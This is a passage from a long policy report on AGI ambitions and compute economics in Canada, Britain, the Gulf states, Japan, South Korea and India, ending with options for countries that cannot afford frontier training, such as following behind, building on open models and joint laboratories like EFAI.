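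Sutton thinks language models are a dead end because they learn by imitating what people have written, not from the results of their own actions. A typical model's parameters also stop changing when training ends. The Alberta Plan describes an agent that senses, acts and learns at every moment, in a world far too complicated for it to model fully.

Such an agent learns mainly from its own surprises. It keeps an estimate of how good each situation is, and after every step it calculates an error:

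error = reward − average reward + value of the new situation − value of the old one

Suppose a robot values the hallway at 10 and the kitchen at 14, and usually earns a reward of 2 per step. It moves from the hallway to the kitchen and earns 1. The error is 1 − 2 + 14 − 10 = 3, so the hallway was better than the robot had estimated, and it raises its estimate of the hallway's value. It needs no training dataset or teacher who knows the right answer.

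The plan has twelve steps, which run from simple continual learning to an agent that sets its own subtasks. A robot that sees a lamp come on might make switching it on a goal, learn a routine for doing so, and learn what usually happens afterward. It could then use the routine as a single step when planning something longer.

Continual learning is hard for today's neural networks. Sutton and colleagues at Alberta showed this in *Nature* in 2024 by training a standard network on 2,000 image recognition tasks in sequence. Its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% to 77%, about as good as a far simpler model. The network kept its ability to learn when the researchers constantly reset a tiny share of its least useful units. This is progress on a weakness of current models. GPT-5, for example, cannot store new long-term memories. But the programme has not produced a system with anything close to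 the general abilities of Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

Sutton's approach is also cheap, because university groups can test its ideas on a few chips. If he is right, the high cost of entering the AGI race comes from pursuing the wrong approach. Canada might still not benefit for long. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that general methods that use ever more computing power work best in the long run, so a successful Alberta agent would be worth most to whoever owned the most chips.

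Bengio founded LawZero, a Montréal non-profit, in 2025 because he fears AI agents with goals of their own. LawZero aims to build a system that explains and predicts without acting, which could warn people when another developer's agent is about to do something dangerous. Canada has pledged C$150 million to LawZero and Germany has pledged €100 million, according to Gowling WLG. LawZero researches very capable AI, but it doesn't aim to build AGI in the usual sense of a system that does people's work.

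### Can Canada afford the entry price?

By the government's own count, it announced C$4.4 billion for AI and digital research infrastructure between 2016 and the end of 2024 (Government of Canada's *Remarks by the Deputy Prime Minister announcing $240 million for Cohere* (2024)). Adding the new money in Budget 2025, AI for All and the Cohere stake gives about C$8.4 billion, or $6 billion. **Everything Ottawa has promised for AI since 2016 would cover half of one year's entry price.**

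| Source of money | US$ billion | Share of one year's entry price ($12 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Federal AI commitments since 2016 | 6.0 | 50% |
| Ottawa's stake in Cohere alone | 1.1 | 10% |
| Cohere's funding round, if it reaches its target | 5.0 | 42% |
| Private investment in Canadian AI companies, 2025 | 4.3 | 36% |
| Yearly operating cash flow of Shopify, Constellation Software and CGI | about 6 | about 50% |

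The rows overlap because the stake in Cohere is part of both the federal total and the funding round. The entry price is twice the cash flow of Canada's three big software companies and ten times the affordability test's limit. None of the three companies is trying to build a frontier model.

Canada could still borrow the money. The entry price of C$17 billion a year is about 0.5% of its yearly output. It is also about 2.4% of the assets of the country's largest pension fund, CPP Investments, which manages more than C$700 billion. But the fund has to seek the best return for pensioners, which is hard to reconcile with putting that much each year into one laboratory that starts far behind.

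Canada's cheap electricity would help only a little. Large industrial customers in Québec have paid about 4 US cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price a gigawatt site would save about $0.4 billion a year compared with the American example, or 3% of the entry price. Québec also requires government approval for new connections above five megawatts, because its spare hydroelectric power is limited.

Budget 2026, published on 5 November, promises Canadian AI companies access to 500 megawatts of computing. The government will attract private builders by promising to cover losses if a customer can't pay (backstops) and to buy computing time (offtake agreements). At the American prices, owning and running that much capacity would cost $4.3 billion to $5 billion a year. The government plans to share the capacity among many firms, and even if one developer got all of it, that would be half the gigawatt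 needed.

The biggest private project is a 1.2-gigawatt site that Bell, the telecoms company, plans to build in Saskatchewan. It would cost C$52.5 billion ($37 billion), six times the federal total. If its customers turn out to be American laboratories, Canada will host work on AGI that it does not control.

Canada has enough AI researchers to staff a laboratory, although slightly more left the country than arrived in 2025. American companies have also been buying its start-ups. Google bought Hinton's in 2013, and ServiceNow bought Montréal's Element AI in 2020. AMD is paying $2.9 billion for the Toronto chip designer Taalas, according to BetaKit's *What does a budget “about entrepreneurs” look like?*. The sellers often stay in Canada, but the buyer decides what to build next. Cohere's promise to keep its headquarters in Canada is meant to prevent this, and is probably the most useful thing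 the federal government got for its money.

### The verdict

1. Does anyone there aim at AGI? Yes, but on a small scale. Sutton's group in Alberta does, while Cohere rejects the goal and the government's targets concern jobs and the use of AI.
2. Does anyone there train models near the frontier? No. Cohere trains its own models, but they are probably well over a year behind.
3. Is anyone spending money on it, or only announcing money? Cohere is spending money on business models, at a small fraction of the entry price. Most of the newest federal money is still only promised.
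4. Who controls the work? Cohere is a Canadian company with many foreign shareholders and, once Ottawa has paid, a small state holding. The University of Alberta and Amii are Canadian, but Sutton's partner in the pursuit of AGI is American.

Canada would move into the trailing group if Cohere began trying to match the best general-purpose models.

| Country | Who aims at AGI | Lag of best home-trained model | Money spent | Who controls the work | Verdict and date |
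|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Sutton's research programme in Alberta; Cohere rejects the goal | Probably well over a year (rough estimate) | Far below the entry price; Cohere had raised about $1.6 billion before its latest round | A domestic company with foreign shareholders; universities | Building an AI industry, with a small academic pursuit of AGI (December 2026) |

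## Britain, the Gulf states, Japan, South Korea and India

In October 2026, the highest-scoring model from outside the United States and China was Mistral's Large 4, which was about a year behind the frontier. Any model under British, Gulf, Japanese, South Korean or Indian control is therefore probably further behind. These countries differ much more in who wants AGI, who funds the work and who could stop it than in how capable their models are.

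### Britain

DeepMind began in London in 2010, aiming to build general intelligence. One of its three founders, Shane Legg, had helped popularise the term AGI a few years earlier. Google bought the company in 2014 for a reported £400 million. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its Californian laboratory, and put DeepMind's Demis Hassabis in charge of the merged group. Hassabis now runs the work on Gemini from London.

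The leaders of DeepMind, which is based in London, negotiated with Google for years over a legal structure that would have given them more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind's income was about £1.5 billion ($1.9 billion) in 2023, nearly all of it from other parts of Google's parent, Alphabet. Google owns the chips that train Gemini, and most of Google's data centres are outside Britain.

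If Google moved DeepMind's research to California, the British government could do little about it. The National Security and Investment Act has let ministers block foreign takeovers of AI companies since January 2022, but they had much narrower powers when Google bought DeepMind.

The government's own AI spending has no connection with Gemini. Its largest AI machine is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in July 2025. It cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100, or less than 1% of what a gigawatt would supply. In its Compute Roadmap that month, the government promised to expand the public AI research machines from 21 "AI exaflops" to 420 by 2030. Since Isambard-AI provides nearly all of the 21, the target works out as follows:

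420 ÷ 21 × 5,448 ≈ 109,000 chips

That would be about 15% of a gigawatt of H100s, shared among academics and small companies.

The government also set up a Sovereign AI Unit in 2025 with up to £500 million to invest in British AI companies and research. The unit aims to give the country a stake in frontier AI, a much smaller ambition than building AGI. All the money together would cover less than three weeks at the entry price. The government's AI Security Institute employs people who understand frontier models well, but it tests other developers' models and doesn't train its own.

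Britain may yet have a domestic candidate in Ineffable Intelligence, which David Silver left DeepMind to found in London. Silver led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo. He took his doctorate under Richard Sutton in Alberta and shares Sutton's view that machines should learn from their own experience. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that he was raising about $1 billion. That would cover one month at the entry price, though his approach may need less computing than a language model.

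### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has plenty of money, land and energy, but few people who have trained a very large model. It has tried to trade those resources for American chips and partners. Two organisations, G42 and MGX, handle most of this. G42 is an AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother. Microsoft owns shares in it. MGX is an Abu Dhabi fund that helped launch Stargate in the United States and bought shares in Anthropic.

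The United States and the UAE announced their main deal in May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, the UAE gained access to Nvidia's chips and other American technology, and in return agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres. It has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, more than twice its yearly economic output.

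The American companies get a place to build quickly. State-backed bodies in the UAE plan the power stations, the transmission lines and much of the demand together. This coordination is harder for rivals to copy than cheap energy, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). One $6.1 billion project combines 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with batteries to supply one gigawatt day and night from 2027. A one-gigawatt gas-fired plant is under construction specifically for data centres.

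#### How much exists

The planned UAE-US AI Campus near Abu Dhabi would have five gigawatts of capacity. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt data centre that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The later phases were still only planned in October 2026, according to The National.

| Stage of Stargate UAE | Power for the chips | H100-equivalents | Estimated cost |
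|---|---|---|---|
| Running in late November 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Due in December 2026 | 200 megawatts | 253,000 | $7.6 billion |
| Due in January 2028 | 1,000 megawatts | 2,021,000 | $37.9 billion |

These estimates come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026). The December date is uncertain because the latest satellite image used to estimate it was taken in November 2025, before the war in Iran. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reports that the first 200 megawatts are nearly finished, and quotes an executive of a state AI company as saying that work on the site "never stopped". Even if they are finished on time, those 200 megawatts would add only about 0.5% to the roughly 50 million H100-equivalents that the world may have by the end of the year.

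Epoch AI thinks G42 will own the chips and OpenAI will use them. If so, the UAE will be hosting part of an American pursuit of AGI in return for rent.

#### What the licences say

The US Commerce Department first approved limited sales in November 2025, letting G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each buy the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Each company's chips would need roughly 60 megawatts of power. The department attached security and reporting conditions, and the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) argues for making them public.

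In July 2026 it went much further. The new rule, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), keeps the licence requirement for advanced chips but exempts a list of buyers. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* names them:

- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies
- G42 and its cloud business, Core42, for 270 days
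- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

MGX isn't on the list, but the department intends to look favourably on applications that involve it.

G42 and Core42 will lose their exemption on 6 April 2027 unless they become "U.S. companies" or the department renews its approval. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export control lawyers do not know what that term means. Registering in an American state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority of its shares. Emirati officials have indicated that they plan to make G42 mostly American-owned, according to the Wall Street Journal's account in Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips*. The UAE would then have secured its chips by giving up control of the company meant to use them.

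The American rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies kept this arrangement. The rule also covers chips already in data centres, and it requires exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The UAE is therefore not free to choose the customers of a data centre, even if it owns it.

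A later administration could also take the chips away. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoun and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. MGX later used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Democrats in Congress call this a conflict of interest, which the White House denies. Some of the Republicans' allies object on security grounds. Michael Sobolik of the conservative Hudson Institute told the Journal that being a good partner against Iran doesn't prove that a country can keep a data centre secure.

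#### The UAE's own models

The UAE does train models. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government laboratory in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B in September 2023. It has 180 billion parameters and trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives

6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

DeepSeek used slightly less than that for V3 fifteen months later and got a far stronger model. Methods had improved in the meantime, but the comparison also shows how much the people who design the training matter.

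G42 and Abu Dhabi's AI university, MBZUAI, built K2 Think on Alibaba's pre-trained Qwen model and presented it in September 2025 as an advanced Emirati reasoning model. The university has since pre-trained its own base model. No Emirati developer has declared AGI its purpose, and the national strategy is mostly about moving the economy away from oil.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia offers the same exchange but has gained less from it. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain in May 2025 to build data centres, models and applications. The state oil company Aramco has owned 49% of Humain since 1 November 2026, and the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, owns the rest, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*.

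Humain wants 1.7 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, three gigawatts by 2030 and more than six by 2034. Its expanded Nvidia order is for up to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 chips, 5% of the 2027 target. Humain has set aside 50 of those megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). A further 100 megawatts are under construction at Neom on the Red Sea coast, and the cloud company Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement for half of them. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* reports that Humain's Nvidia-based cloud is already serving government and business customers, and that machines with AMD chips are also running.

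The financing is also at an early stage. Humain agreed loans of $667 million with a state infrastructure fund. About $290 million of this will go towards 25 megawatts of chips, which would cost about $750 million with servers, at $30 billion per gigawatt. The rest is for substations and grid connections that could eventually serve a gigawatt. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, wants to rely less on shareholders' money and is trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion for a data centre fund.

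PIF had about $900 billion of assets at the end of 2024, so the entry price would equal a little over 1% of that each year. Getting American permission to buy chips is a bigger obstacle. No other Middle Eastern state has the UAE's new chip status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*, so Humain still depends on licences.

Humain also develops ALLaM, a family of Arabic models that the state data authority began, and a chatbot based on it. These are for Arabic speakers, and Humain hasn't tried to match the most advanced models. Its largest known payment is a $3 billion investment in Elon Musk's American company xAI, which it announced in February 2026.

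### What the war in Iran has changed

The war began in February 2026, and Iran answered American and Israeli air strikes by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March Iran damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Reuters reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April the Iranian armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed.

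Reuters, citing six people familiar with the matter, reports that Emirati officials will now probably spread the five-gigawatt campus over several sites around the country, put some buildings underground and add air defences. They are also considering placing the most sensitive data inside mountains. The first phase should go ahead at its current site, with extra protection. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

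Spreading out the campus makes each gigawatt more expensive, because every site needs its own grid connection, cooling and backup power. It also makes the campus less useful for AGI, because long distances between chips slow training. Several smaller sites can serve chatbot users nearly as well as one large site, so the Gulf may end up mostly running models trained elsewhere.

The same war helped the UAE to get the chips. Emirati forces carried out dozens of air strikes on Iran and intercepted hundreds of missiles. The Commerce Department cited this support when it relaxed the rules in July, which made it easier for American companies to get chips there. The war also raised the risk of losing chips kept in the Gulf. A former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned in October that AI facilities across the region could become targets if the fighting resumed.

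### Japan

In June 2024 Masayoshi Son, the founder and head of the investment group SoftBank, told shareholders that he believed he was born to bring about artificial superintelligence. He described it as 10,000 times cleverer than people and expected it within ten years. A year later he said that SoftBank should become its leading provider.

He has backed this with large investments, nearly all of them in America. SoftBank had put $34.6 billion into OpenAI by the end of 2025, for a stake of about 11%, and pledged $30 billion more in 2026. It raised the cash partly by selling its entire Nvidia holding for $5.8 billion and borrowing against its shares in the British chip designer Arm. The $34.6 billion would have paid the entry price for almost three years. SoftBank doesn't control OpenAI, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints the board.

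SoftBank itself had only about 10,000 Nvidia chips in Japan in July 2025, roughly 2% of what a gigawatt site would hold. Its subsidiary SB Intuitions uses them to train Japanese-language models.

Japan's government spends most on chip factories. By March 2025 it had approved up to ¥1.7 trillion (about $11 billion) for Rapidus, a company that aims to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido from 2027. This is nearly a year's entry price, but none of it pays for training models. The economy ministry's GENIAC programme has paid part of model developers' computing bills since 2024. Japanese newspapers reported in December 2025 that the ministry planned to give a new domestic AI venture about ¥1 trillion over five years. That would be about $1.3 billion a year, or 11% of the entry price.

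Japan's other laboratories work on a modest scale. The National Institute of Informatics trained a 172-billion-parameter model from scratch and published it in 2024 with its training data and code. Preferred Networks also trains its own models. Sakana AI, whose co-founder Llion Jones co-invented the transformer, concentrates on methods that need little computing.

The Japanese government's Moonshot research programme is its official project closest to AGI. One of the programme's goals is to develop robots by 2050 that learn and act on their own alongside people. The programme has existed since 2020 and funds robotics research, so it is weak evidence of a national attempt at AGI.

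### South Korea

South Korea's government runs a contest for the best domestic AI model. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. The ministry gives them chips, data and help with hiring, tests their models about every six months and drops the weakest, so that two should remain by 2027. The teams are meant to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's best recent models.

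The ministry requires teams to train their models from scratch. In January 2026 it disqualified Naver, South Korea's largest internet company, because the part of its model that interprets images used trained parameters from Alibaba's Qwen. It also eliminated NC AI for low scores. LG's entry, K-EXAONE, which has 236 billion parameters, did best in that round. The ministry then reopened the contest to one new team.

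The contest's budget is about ₩530 billion ($380 million), or 3% of one year's entry price. The South Korean government's total AI spending in 2026 is about ₩10 trillion ($7 billion), but that includes factory robots and AI in public services.

South Korea has also ordered a lot of chips. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply about 260,000 over several years, divided like this:

| Buyer | Chips |
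|---|---|
| Naver | 60,000 |
| Government projects | 50,000 |
| Samsung | 50,000 |
| SK Group | 50,000 |
| Hyundai | 50,000 |

If all the chips are from the Blackwell generation, they will need about 470 megawatts, almost half the capacity that the entry price covers. But Samsung and Hyundai want theirs largely for factories, cars and robots. By the end of 2025 the government had paid for only about 13,000 chips, at ₩1.46 trillion ($1 billion).

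South Korea's science ministry named AGI in its work plan for 2025, which proposed a research programme of about ₩1 trillion ($0.7 billion) on the core technology. The Korean term for AGI, 범용인공지능, can also mean "general-purpose AI", as the Chinese phrase can, but Korean officials often add the English letters "AGI" to make their meaning clear. The proposal was for research, and the ministry judges the model contest by a different standard. Samsung opened an AGI Computing Lab in 2024, which designs chips for AGI systems but doesn't try to build AGI itself.

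South Korea could afford to spend far more. Its two memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, had a combined operating cash flow of about ₩103 trillion ($75 billion) in 2024, before memory prices soared. The entry price is 16% of that, so the country passes the affordability test. Neither company has shown much interest in building a frontier model, perhaps because they earn money selling memory for other companies' models. Both signed letters of intent with OpenAI in October 2025 to supply memory for Stargate.

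### India

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 104 billion rupees ($1.2 billion) over five years. Its seven parts include computing, datasets, training and finance for start-ups, and none is about AGI. Ministers talk mostly about models for India's languages and uses of AI in farming, health and government.

Private cloud companies bid to supply most of the mission's chips, and the government pays up to 40% of the rent for approved users. This brought the average price down to about 65 rupees ($0.75) an hour, compared with the $2 assumed in DeepSeek's calculation. By late 2025 the pool had about 38,000 chips of various types, and in February 2026 the government announced another 20,000. Even if each were as fast as an H100, the 58,000 chips would equal about 8% of a gigawatt's worth of H100s. Universities, start-ups and public bodies share them.

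Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, received the first large allocation, 4,096 H100s for six months. At full speed that gives

4,096 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 15.8 million seconds ≈ 6.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

In practice, Sarvam could probably get 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> out of them, about as much as Mistral used for Large 4, and it had to fit its trial runs into the same six months. In February 2026 it presented a 105-billion-parameter model that it had trained from scratch and that handles 22 Indian languages. The model is an achievement for a small company, but it doesn't compete with the best Chinese open-weight models, let alone the closed American ones.

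India has spent more slowly than it announced. According to its budget papers, the mission was on course to spend about 10 billion rupees ($110 million) in its first two financial years, less than a tenth of its $1.2 billion total. Even the full amount would come to $240 million a year, or 2% of the entry price.

Indian companies have concentrated on services. Tata Consultancy Services and Infosys, the two largest software exporters, generate about $10 billion of cash a year between them, less than the cost of entering the AGI race. Reliance, Mukesh Ambani's conglomerate, announced in February 2026 that it would invest about $110 billion over seven years, mostly in data centres and the energy for them. Foreign companies have plans on a similar scale, including Google's $15 billion for a site in Visakhapatnam. India has plenty of AI researchers, but many of the best-known ones work in American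 laboratories.

### The verdicts

| Country | Who aims at AGI | Best home-trained model | Largest sum actually spent | Source of the money | Verdict and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Google DeepMind; Ineffable Intelligence on a small scale | Gemini, with the United States; none near the frontier under British control | About £1.5 billion a year at DeepMind's London company (2023); £225 million of public money on Isambard-AI | Alphabet; the government | Hosting the pursuit (December 2026) |
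| United Arab Emirates | No large domestic developer; OpenAI will be a tenant | Falcon and K2 families, well over a year behind | No confirmed total; the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE should cost about $7.6 billion | Companies and funds close to the state, with American partners | Building an AI industry; about to host the pursuit (December 2026) |
| Saudi Arabia | No large domestic developer | ALLaM, for Arabic | $3 billion for shares in xAI (February 2026) | The sovereign wealth fund, joined since by Aramco | Building an AI industry (December 2026) |
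| Japan | SoftBank, through OpenAI | Several Japanese-language models, well over a year behind | $34.6 billion for shares in OpenAI (end of 2025) | SoftBank's borrowing and sales of other shares | Building an AI industry at home and financing an American pursuit of AGI (October 2026) |
| South Korea | The science ministry, as a research topic; its model contest aims to come close to the best | K-EXAONE (January 2026), probably over a year behind | About $1 billion of public money on 13,000 chips (2025) | The government; Samsung, SK, LG and others for their own projects | Trailing, with a far smaller budget than the entry price (October 2026) |
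| India | No large developer | Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model (February 2026), well over a year behind | About $110 million by the IndiaAI Mission (to March 2026) | The government | Building an AI industry (October 2026) |

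## What a country can do if it cannot pay for the frontier

Few governments outside the United States and China are likely to spend $12 billion a year on a single laboratory. The rest have four other options, which they can combine.

| Choice | Rough cost | What the country gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train its own models a year or two behind the leaders | $3 billion to $12 billion a year | Models and an experienced team under its own control | Anyone can already download better models |
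| Build on other developers' models | Thousands to tens of millions of dollars per model | Useful local models, quickly | It depends on the original developer's next release |
| Share a laboratory with other countries | $12 billion a year to stay a year behind, perhaps $125 billion to reach the frontier | A laboratory that no member could fund alone | Members may disagree or leave |
| Trade chips, tools or sites for access | Little money, but much of its bargaining power | Use of the best models | The supplier can withdraw them |

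### Following a year or two behind

Matching last year's best model costs much less than building it first. Better training methods get about three times as much out of each calculation every year, according to a 2025 estimate by Negele and colleagues. Together with the 30% yearly gain in computing per dollar, that cuts the cost of training to a fixed level of capability nearly fourfold a year (3 × 1.3 = 3.9). A run that costs $160 million today would cost about $41 million in a year and $11 million in two. The follower also saves on research, because the leader has already paid for the failed experiments.

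The computation needed to reach a given capability can fall even faster. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index after about 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of training. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150 with about eleven times as much computation. Epoch AI labels its estimate of GPT-5's computation speculative, and neither computation figure includes trial runs.

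Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that compares public and private tests, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make the four-month average closer to eight.

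Even so, these models are good enough for a lot of paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that China's GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

The leaders' spending grows three- to fourfold a year, so staying two years behind them instead of one should cost about $3 billion to $4 billion a year. But a government that paid the full entry price might still end up with a weaker model than the Chinese ones it could download for free. Its money would buy control and a team that could keep developing models if the downloads stopped.

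Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, thinks building second-best models is a bad bargain. In *The Moonshot* (2026), he argues that if the United States restricts its best models, second-best ones won't protect anyone, and if it doesn't, importing the best ones is cheaper. He also expects followers to fall further behind, because the leaders use their own AI agents to speed up research and outsiders can't copy a model they never see.

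Leicht's first argument leaves out temporary restrictions. During the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, a hospital running its own older model could have kept working. He accepts that followers are useful where the frontier doesn't matter, and he would encourage them through ordinary economic policy. His second argument is stronger, because a follower can only overcome the problem it describes by building better agents itself.

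### Building on other developers' models

The cheapest option is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an open-weight model on a smaller set of texts, such as court rulings in the national language. The country can keep its data within its borders and, as with any downloaded model, no outside supplier can switch the model off.

The original developer still decides what the next version will be able to do. Tran (2026) points out in *Who Can Change Course?* that a model hosted at home may also depend on foreign chips, software and updates, and suggests asking whether a practical alternative remains. A ministry that changes supplier may have to rewrite its applications, move its data, redo the fine-tuning and retrain its staff.

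A developer can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, which Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of using. The developer collects the answers, along with the reasoning where the service shows it, and discards the bad answers. This avoids most of the failed attempts that make reinforcement learning expensive. At $25 per million tokens, a million solutions of 5,000 tokens each would cost $125,000, far less than the computing needed to discover them by trial and error. However, the leading American companies forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models, and they can block accounts that try. If they keep their best models private, followers will be unable to distil them.

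A third method is to combine several models. Sakana AI, a Tokyo laboratory, trained a small language model called Fugu to pick which other companies' models to call for each part of a job. The user sees a single service. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* claims, based on the company's own results, that the larger version, Fugu Ultra, matches Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview on leading tests, without the risk of export controls. In August 2026 the company reported, again from its own results, that version 1.1 beat Fable 5 on complex coding and reasoning tasks without calling Fable at all (Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu*).

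The claim about export controls is only partly true. Fugu can call other models if one supplier cuts it off, but it gets weaker if several cut it off at once. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* therefore distinguishes this resilience from true sovereignty, and notes that Sakana hasn't said how much the extra calls cost. Fugu gives Japan a choice of suppliers and some skill in combining their models, but no control over any of them.

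### Sharing a laboratory

Supporters of a joint laboratory usually cite CERN and Airbus as precedents. At CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, member states pay roughly in proportion to their national income and share the results. Airbus began with government loans and now sells aircraft around the world. Public AI (2025) proposed an "Airbus for AI", a frontier laboratory that governments and companies would own together. Airbus is probably the better comparison, because a frontier model is worth money and has military uses.

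The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that a group of countries could still afford frontier training. It counts more than €20 billion of European computing, but most of that is for unbuilt gigafactories. It also says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that figure includes people who left for American companies years ago.

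#### The European Future AI Initiative

Seven European governments have started a small joint laboratory. On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). A consortium of the states will own a non-profit company that will hire researchers and choose projects. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, it is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027.

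EFAI's founders value its first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners, including AMD and the German group Schwarz, have promised €800 million over five years, some of it in computing time and engineering help instead of cash, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. That is about $184 million a year. The seven states are also considering giving the laboratory 100 million chip-hours a year, worth $200 million at $2 an hour. Together, the two contributions would be about 3% of the entry price.

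The chip-hours are more useful than their price suggests. If the chips are as fast as H100s, they could do

100 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second = 3.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

at full speed each year, and perhaps 1.2 to 1.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> in practice. That is enough for one large final training run a year, but only if EFAI spends nearly all its hours on it and can use thousands of chips at one site. Instead, it plans to divide the time among projects on simulation, new learning methods and models of the physical world.

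#### What it would cost to reach the frontier

Leicht estimated the cost of a joint laboratory that could catch up with the leading American ones. He warns that his numbers could be far off, but thinks they are the right order of magnitude.

| Item | $bn over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips in secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Electricity subsidies, payments to host regions and other ways of keeping voters on side | 80 |
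| Staff | 65 |
| Buying teams and technology from existing companies | 25 |
| Renting computing power until the data centres open | 25 |
| Energy and grid connections | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents | 3 |
| **Total** | **486–511** |

He rounds this to $500 billion, or $125 billion a year, about ten times the entry price. His laboratory would aim for the frontier and would have to buy several years' worth of hardware at the start. He thinks it could release a frontier model within about two years of launch if everything went well, but he doesn't expect governments to pay for it.

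#### Adding up the members' contributions

Leicht considers the EU, Canada and Australia the most likely members. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join reliably, because they depend on the United States for their security. The first column of numbers below shows the money already announced or reported for AI models and computing, assuming the laboratory could have all of it. The second shows what the laboratory would get if each member gave 0.05% of its yearly economic output.

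| Member | Existing promises, $bn a year | 0.05% of output, $bn a year |
|---|---|---|
| EU and its member states | 2.5 | 10.4 |
| Canada | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Australia | not counted | 0.9 |
| **Likely members** | **3.1** | **12.5** |
| Japan | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Britain | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| South Korea | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| **All six** | **4.7** | **17.5** |

The existing promises are mainly the public money for gigafactories, Canada's new strategy and its stake in Cohere, and Japan's planned support for a domestic developer. I have spread most of them over five years, and some of the money is unconfirmed. **The likely members' promises would cover about a quarter of the entry price, and all six members' promises would cover about 40%.**

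The countries could afford far more, as the second column shows. The likely members could meet the entry price with 0.05% of their output, or 0.14% if the price tripled. Leicht's version would take 0.5%. European governments already share the cost of large projects. In November 2025, for example, they promised the European Space Agency €22.1 billion over three years.

The space agency, however, places contracts in each country roughly in proportion to what that country pays. A laboratory run that way would scatter its chips and staff, which would slow training. AI Productivity's *AI Alliance Launches Project Tapestry to Build Frontier AI Through Global Coalition* describes a project to test whether Swiss, Indian, Emirati and Singaporean institutions can share frontier-scale work anyway, but the project is still being planned.

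### Trading on what a country holds

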